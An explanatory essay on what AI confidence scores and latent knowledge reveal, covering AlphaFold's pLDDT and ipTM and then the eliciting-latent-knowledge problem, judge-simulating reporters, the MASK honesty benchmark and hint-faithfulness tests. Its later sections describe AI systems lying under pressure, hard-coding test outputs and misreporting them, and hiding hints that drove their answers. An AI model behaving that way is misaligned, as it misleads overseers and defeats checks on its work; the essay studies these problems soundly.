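Errors are more common for complexes of several molecules. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *CONFIDE*, studied molecular glues, which are drugs that make two proteins stick together. They predicted these complexes with a network of the same kind as AlphaFold 3 and found a rank correlation of only 0.42 between pLDDT and the accuracy of the prediction. Some predictions had good scores even though they placed atoms impossibly close together. Gao and colleagues were promoting a rival score, which reached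 0.73 when combined with pLDDT, so independent tests would be useful. But the low correlation for pLDDT alone is unsurprising, because a score of local accuracy is a weak guide to whether three separate molecules are in the right places.

### Reading ipTM as a probability

AlphaFold's ipTM score estimates how similar the predicted arrangement of a complex is to the real one, so an ipTM of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the prediction is right. To get that probability from the score, one first has to decide how similar the prediction must be to count as right.

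Sagadinov and colleagues worked out what happens when people skip that step. They used DockQ, a standard measure of how well a predicted contact surface matches the measured one. Its accepted thresholds are 0.23 for acceptable, 0.49 for medium and 0.80 for high quality. A prediction is usually much more likely to pass 0.23 than 0.80, so a single ipTM usually cannot equal both probabilities.

The researchers sorted predictions into ten groups by ipTM, compared the average score in each group with the share that passed, and averaged the gaps. They also fitted a correction for each threshold by finding the non-decreasing curve that best converts scores into observed success rates. They always tested the correction on complexes they had not used to fit it. The general set contained 1,922 complexes. They then applied the correction from that set, unchanged, to 304 complexes from the public database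 of AlphaFold predictions.

| Threshold | General set, raw ipTM | General set, corrected | Database set, raw ipTM | Database set, general correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 7.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| Medium | 19.6 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| High | 44.3 | 1.2 | 30.9 | 8.1 |

(The figures are average gaps between score and success rate, in percentage points.)

The raw score is badly misleading at the high threshold. The correction removes almost all of the error on complexes like those it was derived from, but on the database set it was worse than no correction at two of the three thresholds.

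This happens because the success rate at a given score depends on what share of all the predictions are good. Suppose that 80% of good predictions and 10% of bad ones score above some cut-off. If half of all the predictions are good, then 89% of those above the cut-off are good. If only one in ten is good, the figure falls to 47%, although the score works just as well as before. The 304 database complexes all had experimental evidence that the proteins bind, so they probably included a larger share of good predictions than the general set.

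ipTM remained a good way of ranking. Given one complex from the general set that passed the medium threshold and one that failed, ipTM was higher for the one that passed 91% of the time. Sagadinov and colleagues also found that fitting a new correction to about 30 complexes from the database set was enough to improve on the raw score's average gap at the two lower thresholds, and that even fewer were enough at the high one. Of course, this requires 30 measured structures of the kind in question, and people often turn to AlphaFold because they have none.

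The fault here is mostly the reader's, since ipTM measures something different from what people take it to measure. People can misread pLDDT in the same way, since a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place.

### Mutations

Many diseases come from a change to a single amino acid in a protein, and biologists want to know how the change affects the protein's shape. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, tested AlphaFold 3 on this with 6,967 pairs of a normal protein and a version with one amino acid changed. Every normal protein had at least five separate crystal structures, which showed how much its shape varies without a mutation. They divided the average difference between mutant and normal structures by this variation, so a ratio of 1 means the mutation made no detectable difference.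 The ratio averaged about 2 at the site of the mutation and fell to nearly 1 within 12 to 15 ångströms.

Across all the pairs, the deformation AlphaFold predicted at the mutation site correlated with the measured deformation at about 0.55. For mutations that deformed the protein by more than five standard deviations of its ordinary variation, the correlation dropped to about 0.2. In one potassium channel, the real mutant differed clearly from the normal protein near the changed residue, but AlphaFold's structure for the mutant looked like the normal protein.

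Liu and colleagues found that keeping only AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions did not help. The correlation was about the same at every level of pLDDT, and when they kept only residues with scores of 90 or more, it fell faster as the mutations became more severe. AlphaFold's real performance may be lower still, because most of these mutants were in its training data. On 181 mutant sequences that were not, the correlation was lower throughout and turned negative for the strongest deformations.

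A high pLDDT on a mutant can nevertheless be correct. Terwilliger's team found that distances between nearby atoms differ by about 0.1 ångströms from one crystal to another, and the average mutation roughly doubles the ordinary variation, so most of the changes are probably well under 0.5 ångströms. lDDT does not penalize errors of that size. AlphaFold could predict the normal protein's shape for every such mutant with a pLDDT of 95, and the actual lDDT could also be 95, but the prediction would be useless to someone who wants to know what the mutation did. For the strongest deformations, however, a high pLDDT can be wrong.

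### Designing proteins to score well

Protein design is a harsher test of the score than the tests above, which all used proteins chosen without regard to it. Designers start from a random sequence, change one amino acid at a time, and keep the changes that raise AlphaFold's confidence. After many thousands of steps, they have a sequence unlike any in nature, for which AlphaFold predicts a definite structure with a high score.

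*Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas et al., 2022) reports tests of a batch of such proteins. When the researchers made them in bacteria, most were insoluble, meaning that they clumped together instead of dissolving. The researchers then kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences with new ones from ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences for a given backbone. Most of the resulting proteins dissolved, and many also assembled as intended. So the shapes were generally possible, and the problem was the sequences that the search had found.

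This is unsurprising, because there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids. If AlphaFold were wrongly confident about only one in a billion of them, that would still be 10¹²¹ sequences, and a search that only tries to raise the confidence score can find them. KataGo was vulnerable in the same way to an opponent trained only to beat it. A forecast that is accurate on the kinds of cases seen in training can fail badly on cases chosen because the forecast is high.

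Insolubility doesn't strictly refute a high pLDDT. The score estimates how well the prediction would match a measured structure, and AlphaFold learned to make that estimate entirely from proteins that had one. If a protein never settles into a shape, or clumps before anyone can measure it, there is no measured structure to compare with the prediction. The score is conditional on a structure existing, so it doesn't measure whether one will exist, which a designer needs to know. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the same gap in natural proteins, where AlphaFold predicted nearly normal shapes for mutants already known to be unstable.

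Selecting training data by confidence score also affects what later systems learn. Jumper and colleagues added only the more confident of AlphaFold's own predictions to its training data. SimpleFold's developers went much further, training on about two million predicted structures, chosen largely by pLDDT, and some 160,000 measured ones. Such filtering removes many errors, but it lets confident ones through, and the next network learns them as if they were measurements.

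### Whether the protein moves

Proteins bend, and some switch between quite different shapes as they work. AlphaFold outputs one structure at a time and was not trained to indicate whether a protein has others, but its confidence scores contain some information about movement.

Disordered stretches of protein, which have no fixed shape, tend to get low scores. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested pLDDT as a detector of disorder on a standard benchmark. Given one disordered and one ordered residue, the disordered one had the lower score about 90% of the time, which was competitive with the best specialised program. Another AlphaFold output, trained to predict whether a residue would show up in an experiment, did slightly better, at 92%. The researchers advise reading long stretches with scores below 50 as a prediction of disorder rather than a structure.

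But a low pLDDT score has other possible causes. The region may take a definite shape only when it binds to another protein that wasn't in AlphaFold's input, or it may have a definite shape on its own that AlphaFold failed to find. pLDDT doesn't distinguish a region with no fixed structure from one whose structure AlphaFold can't predict. A large predicted aligned error between two halves of a protein is ambiguous in the same way, because the halves may move freely or AlphaFold may be unable to predict how they fit together.

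High scores are ambiguous too. Suppose a protein spends half its time in each of two shapes, and AlphaFold predicts the first. Its structure would score 95 against a crystal of the first shape and 55 against a crystal of the second. If the confidence network has learned this, its best single forecast is the average, 75, which looks like moderate doubt about one structure. The 50 probabilities behind that forecast might have two separate peaks, which would be much better evidence of two shapes. If the archive contains only the first shape, nothing in training would push the forecast below 95. This seems to explain the largest overestimate of pTM that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found in 151 long proteins, where the prediction disagreed with the measured structure but looked like a plausible alternative shape for the same protein.

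The score also has little to do with how a protein gets into its shape. Gao and colleagues compared pLDDT with the measured folding speeds of a small set of simple proteins and found a rank correlation of 0.33, which could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

### A folding energy that AlphaFold never states

A protein tends to fold into one of the arrangements of its atoms with the lowest energy. AlphaFold's designers did not give it a formula for this energy, but it takes related sequences as input, and positions that touch in the folded protein often change together over the course of evolution. So AlphaFold might work by inferring contacts from related sequences, without having learned what makes one shape more stable than another.

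Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022). They gave AlphaFold a single sequence, without the related sequences, and a candidate structure that could be anywhere from right to badly wrong. They entered the candidate where AlphaFold accepts known structures of similar proteins as hints, and hid its amino acids' identities so that the network couldn't simply match them to the sequence. They then ranked the candidates by AlphaFold's confidence scores combined with how far its output had moved from each candidate. This ranking matched the candidates' true accuracy better than existing methods did.

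A network that only read contacts from related sequences could not have done this, because it had none to read. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, and that it needs related sequences mainly to find the right region among an enormous number of possible shapes. This fits an earlier finding by Jumper and colleagues that AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences, but that beyond about 100, more of them hardly help. They suggested that the network needs the sequences to find the rough shape early on, but not to refine it. AlphaFold also places hydrogen bonds well, although its loss has no term for them, and it can leave the right gap for a zinc ion that it doesn't represent.

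"Energy" may be too strong a word for what AlphaFold has learned. Measured structures are mostly low-energy ones, so a network that had learned what they look like for a given sequence would rank candidates in much the same order as one that had learned the physics. Telling a good fold from a bad one is also a coarse test. A single mutation can make a protein unstable while changing its energy only slightly, and a network with an accurate energy function should detect that change. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that AlphaFold often doesn't. The evidence supports the view that AlphaFold has learned roughly which shapes suit which sequences, but it gives weaker support for AlphaFold's ability to make fine comparisons.

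Whatever this quantity is, it counts as latent knowledge, because AlphaFold uses it to choose a structure but doesn't output it. Roney and Ovchinnikov probed it by arranging the inputs so that the confidence scores would depend on it, a use DeepMind had not trained the scores for. Jumper and colleagues extracted something else by training a separate structure-building module for each of the network's 48 blocks, which showed the shape the network would predict at each stage. For one bacterial protein, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks, but for a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

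The scores also do not show what a prediction was based on. Jumper and colleagues repeated the CASP14 predictions without two of the databases AlphaFold searches for related sequences. Average accuracy dropped by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, but most proteins barely changed, and a few lost more than 20 points. Those few depended on sequences from the missing databases, and identifying them took a second run. A prediction can have a pLDDT of 95 whether it rests on a close relative whose structure is already known, on thousands of related sequences, or on what the network has learned about what folds well.

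## Why better knowledge does not lead to honest answers: the argument and its objections

AlphaFold learned to report its own accuracy by training on measured structures. No archive records what a given prediction was based on, so nobody could have trained it to report that in the same way.

Many questions come in pairs like this. People can check what Alice says but not what she is thinking, or whether they are coughing but not what their immune system is doing. The researcher Paul Christiano gave these examples in 2020, when he wrote about what he called inaccessible information. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* explains the term as covering facts that a system may learn because they help it predict, but that its trainers can't easily get out of it because they have nothing to compare its statements with. Latent knowledge is a wider category. It also includes a follow-up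 move that Leela works out without stating, even though anyone can find that move by playing on.

The argument that outcome training does not bring honest answers has four premises:

- Outcome training rewards a system only for outputs that someone can check.
- To do well on those outputs, a system has to represent some facts that nobody can check.
- Nothing in the objective rewards the system for putting those representations into words.
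- If a judge then marks the system's answers, and training rewards high marks, a system that reports its own estimates and a system that predicts the marks can score equally.

If all four hold, a system's behaviour in training does not settle whether it will answer honestly.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrated the argument with an imaginary vault. The vault protects a diamond, and an AI system operates its locks and traps. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted video looks just as good. The predictor can't forecast the video after tampering unless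 its calculation takes the tampering into account, so it has the information people need but outputs only a video.

The developers could add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on simple plans, where people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do well in that training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Since the judge need not be a person, Friedl and colleagues call this second kind of reporter an evaluation simulator.

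### A commentator with a perfect record

A chess version makes the two easier to compare. Suppose developers give a strong engine a commentator that can read every number the engine's network computes. Its only task is to say who would win with best play: White, Black or neither. They train it on positions with at most seven pieces, for which endgame tables give the answer, and then test it on 1,000 more. A judge marks the answers by looking up each position in the tables.

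Suppose the engine's estimate is right in all 1,000 positions. A direct translator puts that estimate into words and scores 1,000. An evaluation simulator has learned that the judge marks answers against the tables, so it uses the engine's estimate to predict the table's entry and reports that prediction. It also scores 1,000.

Then the developers ask about a crowded middlegame. White has sacrificed a queen, as in AlphaZero's line, and the engine estimates that White is winning. No table covers the position. The judge counts the pieces and thinks that Black is winning. The direct translator answers "White" and the simulator answers "Black". If the judge marks these answers too, she will mark the direct translator's honest answer wrong.

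The perfect score gives the developers no evidence about which commentator they have. Suppose that before the test they thought a translator was three times as likely as a simulator. Both would be certain to score 1,000, so the odds after the test are still three to one. The test does rule out worse commentators, since one that guessed among the three answers would have a 1 in 3¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right. But testing another 10,000 table positions would not help the developers tell the translator from the simulator.

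Errors in the marking can give the simulator a higher score than the translator. A king and two knights can sometimes beat a king and a pawn, but suppose the judge marks from memory and believes they never can. If five of the 1,000 positions are wins of this kind, the translator gets them right and loses five marks. The simulator has learned her mistaken belief and loses none. Random slips don't give the simulator this advantage, because nobody can predict which answers they will affect.

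| How the judge marks | Direct translator | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| From the tables, without error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| From the tables, with five random slips | 995 | 995 |
| From memory, wrong about five two-knight endings | 995 | 1,000 |

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the Christiano report (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), reaches the same result with a list of questions whose answers are labelled right or wrong. The rules "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what she thinks is true" both fit every example if all the labels are correct, but only the second does if one label is mistaken.

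The toy case does leave out one difficulty for the simulator. The commentator's answers are marked against the tables, not the judge's own analysis, so this training gives it no reason to learn how she misreads crowded positions, and it would have to know that already. A language model that had read thousands of chess books and forum arguments might, but a network that had seen only chess positions would not.

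### Three theorems

Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of these results. They describe the world as variables linked by cause and effect, and the training reward depends only on variables the developers can observe. They call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the answers with the highest expected reward no matter how its circumstances change.

They first show when honest answers are also true. The agent's observations must settle the matter, so that someone with a correct model of the world would be certain of the answer. The agent must also be capable enough. Let δ be its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If y* is the true answer and o is what the agent observes, the proof gives

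Pr_A(Y = y* | o) ≥ 1 − Cδ,

where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once δ is small enough for Cδ to fall below one half, the agent gives the truth a higher probability than all the alternatives together. If C were 20, any regret below 0.025 would do. The truth is then its best guess, so the honest answers are exactly the true ones.

The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), which contains a proof that any agent able to adapt well to changed circumstances must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what. It therefore needs that paper's assumptions as well as some of its own:

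- The agent makes a single decision with a single reward, and the best decision depends on the circumstances. Even then, the result covers "almost all" such environments.
- The agent's answer affects nothing in the world except its reward.
- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.
- The agent makes the best possible use of its model, however much calculation that takes.

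The theorem ignores limits on calculation, which matter in chess. An engine has the whole position, which is enough information to determine who wins, but it can't do the full calculation. The theorem's practical lesson is that when a judge can see the truth, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. For example, a referee who is paid for every call that an infallible video review confirms does best by calling what he believes, even if his beliefs are sometimes wrong.

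Friedl and colleagues call a judge's mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most probable truth differs from the most probable verdict. The next result is that if the judge makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because the answer that matches the verdict gets the highest reward. The two-knight endings are an example.

The guarantee holds only for a perfect maximiser. In the example, the direct translator loses only half a percent of the marks, and a real training run might end before the system had learned the judge's quirk. The proof also determines the agent's answers only in the training circumstances. A translator that made an exception for two-knight endings would get every mark and still answer honestly about the queen sacrifice.

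Finally, suppose the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer that the judge will accept. The same policies are best for both goals in training, but in other circumstances the goals sometimes call for opposite answers. An agent that always pursued the judge's approval would therefore look faultless in training. If the training method does not favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce that agent.

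The theorem shows that a trained system may be a simulator, but not how likely this is. It would be true whether one trained system in a million were a simulator or nearly all of them were. Even so, it means that developers who train on behaviour alone, with a judge who could ever be wrong, can't guarantee from a system's record that it is honest. This is a serious limit for anyone who means to rely on the system's answers without checking them.

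### Orbits without gravity

Good prediction may not require facts that nobody can check. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws, where engineers train a network to predict the positions of the planets. The essay presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, because that is the most compact way to predict far ahead. Nobody in that world could check a written account of the laws, so rewarding accounts that seem plausible would teach the network only to sound plausible. A commenter disputed that the network would need to discover Newton's laws. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the stars without them, so a network might do the same for the planets.

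Later experiments support the commenter. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that accurately predicted orbits, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. But when researchers tested it on the forces acting on the planets, its answers followed a nonsensical law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and learned only roughly which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Without accurate distances, it could not compute a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the examples so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. When the network could see a long record of positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as the astronomer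 Johannes Kepler might have done. When it could see only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. So two networks can both follow an orbit even if only one has an estimate of the force that people could ask it to report.

There are also general results about what competent systems must represent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can follow a wide range of instructions made up of many steps. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its choices reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

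√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent that does at least 80% as well as possible on goals of up to 251 steps, and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most √(0.5 / 200) = 0.05. There is also a proof that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not have a model of the world.

In their setting, however, the agent sees the whole state of the world, so the theorem covers how the world responds to actions, not hidden facts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world, treating predictions as bets. Suppose the best bets after two histories are opposite, and each would win 90% of the time. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories must bet the same way, so it wins only half its bets on average. The memory of an agent that does nearly as well as possible must therefore differ between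 the two histories.

Nayebi acknowledges that nothing forces an agent to distinguish states that its tasks never test. The theorem requires memory to separate histories that lead to different observations, so it doesn't require any estimate of a fact that never affects what the agent observes. He also shows that an agent could know exactly what each action tends to cause and still not know what would have happened on a particular occasion had it acted differently, and some explanations depend on facts of that kind.

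The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A good predictor has to represent whatever separates the outcomes it forecasts, which may or may not include the fact people want to ask about. When it doesn't, the failure is easy to miss. If someone asked the ellipse-fitting network about gravity, the only honest answer would be that it has no estimate, but training a system to satisfy a judge would encourage it to state a law anyway.

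### Learning honesty on easy questions

A program can learn to do more than its training rewards. One that learned to predict the planets' positions a week ahead by simulating gravity would probably also predict them a year ahead, even though it was never scored on predictions that far ahead. Similarly, a commentator that learned to report the engine's estimate on table positions might continue to do so in the middlegame. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate what it worked out.

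But a habit of simulating people transfers just as well. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's label. Both rules generalize to code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, but there they give different answers. To expect honest answers about such code, we need a reason to think the system learned to predict correctness.

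Developers can try to penalize a reporter that imitates human judgment by training it on hard questions with known answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could operate the vault herself, try to fool others who watch the video, and then label what really happened. Similarly, a chess composer knows the solution to her puzzle even when strong players miss it, so a reporter that imitated those players would score lower.

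A better simulator could check every trick a human composer might have thought of, and so solve every puzzle people can set. It would still give the wrong answer where the truth depends on something no person would have considered. Developers could give the judge AI assistants that help her understand more, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that her understanding could keep up at a reasonable cost. For example, training a more powerful AlphaFold might cost much less than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, there would always be some predictions whose basis no judge had learned to understand.

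*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different way of encouraging transfer. Its developers train a language model under judges of varying quality and tell it how good each judge is. When they use the model, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal judge. This training rewards the model for learning how answers should change as judges improve, which training under one fixed judge does not. But no ideal judge graded answers during training, so the model still has to extrapolate to that case.

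### Systems that already have words

An example in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* suggests that language models have the problem too, even though they have learned words for almost everything people ask about and need no separate reporter. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a weaker language model answered that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The essay supposes that the advanced model, if asked directly, would also say that this is a superstition. It gave the bad-luck answer because it had learned to continue text, and sentences about breaking mirrors often end with bad luck.

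So a system can have the relevant knowledge and the words to express it without reliably connecting the two. Asking for the truth may help, because text that follows such a request is often true. But the request prompts the system to produce what usually follows those words, which may differ from what it knows. Christiano and colleagues worry that as language models improve, people will find it harder to tell whether a model's words explain its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

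### The cost of simulating a judge

Simulating a judge looks like extra work, because the simulator has to reproduce her reasoning from what she can see, while the translator only has to look up what the predictor has already worked out. If the developers penalised long calculations, the translator might score higher than a simulator with equal marks.

This argument seems good for the chess commentator. The engine already has a value output, and reading it takes the same amount of computation however large the engine grows. Other questions are harder to translate. Whether the black king is in danger may depend on thousands of numbers scattered through the network. Christiano and colleagues point out that the computation needed to translate can keep rising as the predictor gets bigger, while the computation needed to simulate the judge depends only on the judge. If a predictor kept track of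 10¹³ quantities, answering almost any question might mean consulting a large share of them. At some size, simulating the judge takes less computation than translating, and the penalty then favors simulation. A penalty on the reporter's complexity fails for the same reason.

The penalty on calculation is more promising, because a person's reasoning about a hard case can also take a lot of computation to reproduce, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. For the penalty to help, the training questions would have to be hard enough that simulating the judge well takes more computation than translating, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can assemble such a set. Some hard questions would not help, such as those whose answers depend on breaking a good cipher, because the predictor doesn't have those answers either.

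"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes several other penalties and a possible way around each one. One idea is to reward reporters that use the predictor's early calculations. The predictor works out that a robber takes the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge could answer sooner than one that works out what people will believe. But a robber could first disable the camera in a way nobody will ever notice, and only then decide whether to steal. Once the camera is disabled, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter rewarded for using early calculations would then do best to answer "safe", even if the robber goes on to take the diamond.

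Another idea is to compare answers across similar cases. The commentator could be asked about the queen sacrifice, and again a few moves later, when White's attack is obvious. A simulator would change its answer from "Black" to "White" although both sides had played the best moves, and the judge would notice that something was wrong. Developers could train against such contradictions. That would reward whatever looks consistent to the judge, and a simulator could learn to plan its answers to look consistent. But it would have to consider many positions that the judge might ask about later, which is far more work than answering one question, so honesty might still be the easiest policy. Christiano and colleagues think this is possible and consider their own objection to the idea far from conclusive.

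"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any proposed method that would fail for even one conceivable system, whether or not a real system resembles it. Its list of failures is therefore good evidence that nobody in 2021 had a method guaranteed to work, but poor evidence about what ordinary training usually produces. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, then put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

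### What training prefers

Friedl and colleagues' result about judges who are perfect in training assumes that the training method is indifferent between capable agents. Taken literally, this is false of every real method. If one of two equally good networks is much easier to reach from the starting parameters, training will usually find that one, so it might well favour translators.

A method is indifferent between two agents, however, if it may produce either for all the developers know. So the theorem describes ignorance that research could reduce. If researchers found that a method reliably produces direct translators, the theorem's assumption of indifference would fail for that method. They would need to test it on cases where they know the judge is wrong, because cases where the judge is right can't distinguish the two agents. The argument gives no grounds for putting the chances at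 50%, or at any other figure, although *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* suggests that the outcome will depend on inscrutable reasons or something like a coin flip.

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result also applies only to training that depends solely on what the agent does. Researchers who can see how a system arrives at its answers have another source of evidence. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* argues that they will need it, and that the problem comes from building systems by search, in which engineers score whole candidates from outside and keep the best. The essay contrasts this with a chopstick factory, which doesn't make sticks of random shapes in one building and grade them in another. It recommends that engineers design more of a system's workings so that they understand why it should be honest. One commenter, who works on designs of this kind, replied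 that the difficulty would remain, because a learning system that has read a book contains things its designers did not put there, however well they understood it beforehand.

### When the concepts do not match

A direct translator needs something in the system that corresponds to the question. In the vault, a person might think of the diamond as inside the room, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at every point in space. Translating the predictor's record into the person's terms is laborious but straightforward, because the reporter can search the points until it finds the diamond and then check which description fits.

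Christiano and colleagues are more worried about systems whose concepts don't line up neatly with human ones. They imagine searching for the model of the world that would let people predict the vault's video best, and then having people adopt it. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people would predict the video very well without knowing how to answer a question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs the universe. With enough study, the match between parts of the program and everyday things might become obvious, but they do not know how to describe that recognition well enough to train a reporter on it.

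Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside, but they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that matches nothing in one's model of the world. Their question could be an objection to the whole argument. If the system has no estimate of the thing asked about, there is no direct translator that training could fail to find, and nobody has been misled about what the system knows.

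The objection fails for many important questions. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and to systems that can predict how people would use those words in almost any situation. Such a system understands the question, and if it took the theft into account when predicting the video, it has the answer. Which side wins a chess position is also a plain question.

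An engine may prefer a move because of a great many small advantages, which leaves an honest commentator with no short reason to give. A judge who expects one will mark the honest answer down. A commentator that simulates the judge can always find a reason she will accept, because it works with her concepts and not the engine's. In these cases the made-up reason scores higher than the honest answer, even in training.

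## Language models that solve checkable problems and describe how they did it

Developers train language models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The same model can then describe how it got there, whereas a chess engine needs a separate commentator to explain its moves. Researchers can therefore measure competence and reporting in one system.

### What the reward covers

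The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The model reads a problem, writes out its reasoning and finishes with an answer. A checker compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. If c is the written reasoning, a is the answer and r(a) is the checker's mark, training raises

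Σ p(c, a) · r(a),

which is the probability of each possible transcript multiplied by its mark, added up over all transcripts. The mark depends on a alone.

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker tries the program on three lists. The model finds those lists in a file, writes a program that prints the three correct results, and passes. It might then describe the trick accurately, or describe a general sorting method that it never wrote. Both transcripts earn a reward of 1, so the accurate description has no advantage.

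Reasoning that comes before the answer is more constrained, because the model uses it as scratch paper. To multiply 47 by 86, it might write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, and add them to get 4,042. If it wrote 272 by mistake, it would probably answer 4,032 and get no reward. So training favours steps that help the model reach the answer, but not mentioning everything that influenced the answer, such as a tip in the question.

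### Statements under pressure

To test whether a model states what it believes, researchers need evidence of the belief other than the statement itself. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 examples for this purpose in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). It also has neutral questions about the proposition and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. A pressure prompt might ask the model to write a press statement for a campaign that wants the rate to look much lower.

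The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model then identifies which answer the pressured statement gives, and a program compares that answer with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie, even if the belief was wrong. Evasive statements do not count as lies, nor do statements from a model with no consistent belief. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

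Lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. None of the leading models stated its belief plainly in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have avoided the question or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27%. The honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so a model that always avoided the question would score 100%.

Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Some of the drop in honesty scores may come from the scoring, because larger models answered the neutral questions consistently more often and so had more beliefs to contradict. For example, a small model that has consistent beliefs in 60 of 100 examples and contradicts half of them lies 30 times and scores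 70%. A large model that has consistent beliefs in 90 examples and also contradicts half of them lies 45 times and scores 55%. Other versions of the measure also gave negative correlations, but slightly weaker ones. The safer conclusion is that greater scale did not make these models more honest.

Models released since then score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's own test results, gives MASK honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. The improvement was not steady, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both scored below the best earlier model. Some of it may also have come from models having seen the 1,000 public examples, or from models evading questions more often. Even so, a lie rate of about 5% is strong evidence against the view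 that models must become less honest as they become more capable. According to projecttrust's *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, few other developers have published MASK scores for their newer models, so nobody yet knows whether the 2025 pattern across companies still holds.

### Hints that decide the answer

MASK tests statements about the world. Another experiment tests whether a model's written reasoning describes what led to its answer. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

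Anthropic ran this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Anthropic also studied models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward. These models used the hints increasingly often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, as one would expect if the reward covers only the answer.

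Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favours the option, that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation, and that the answer comes from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. A language model used as a judge classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

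| Hint | Cases | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
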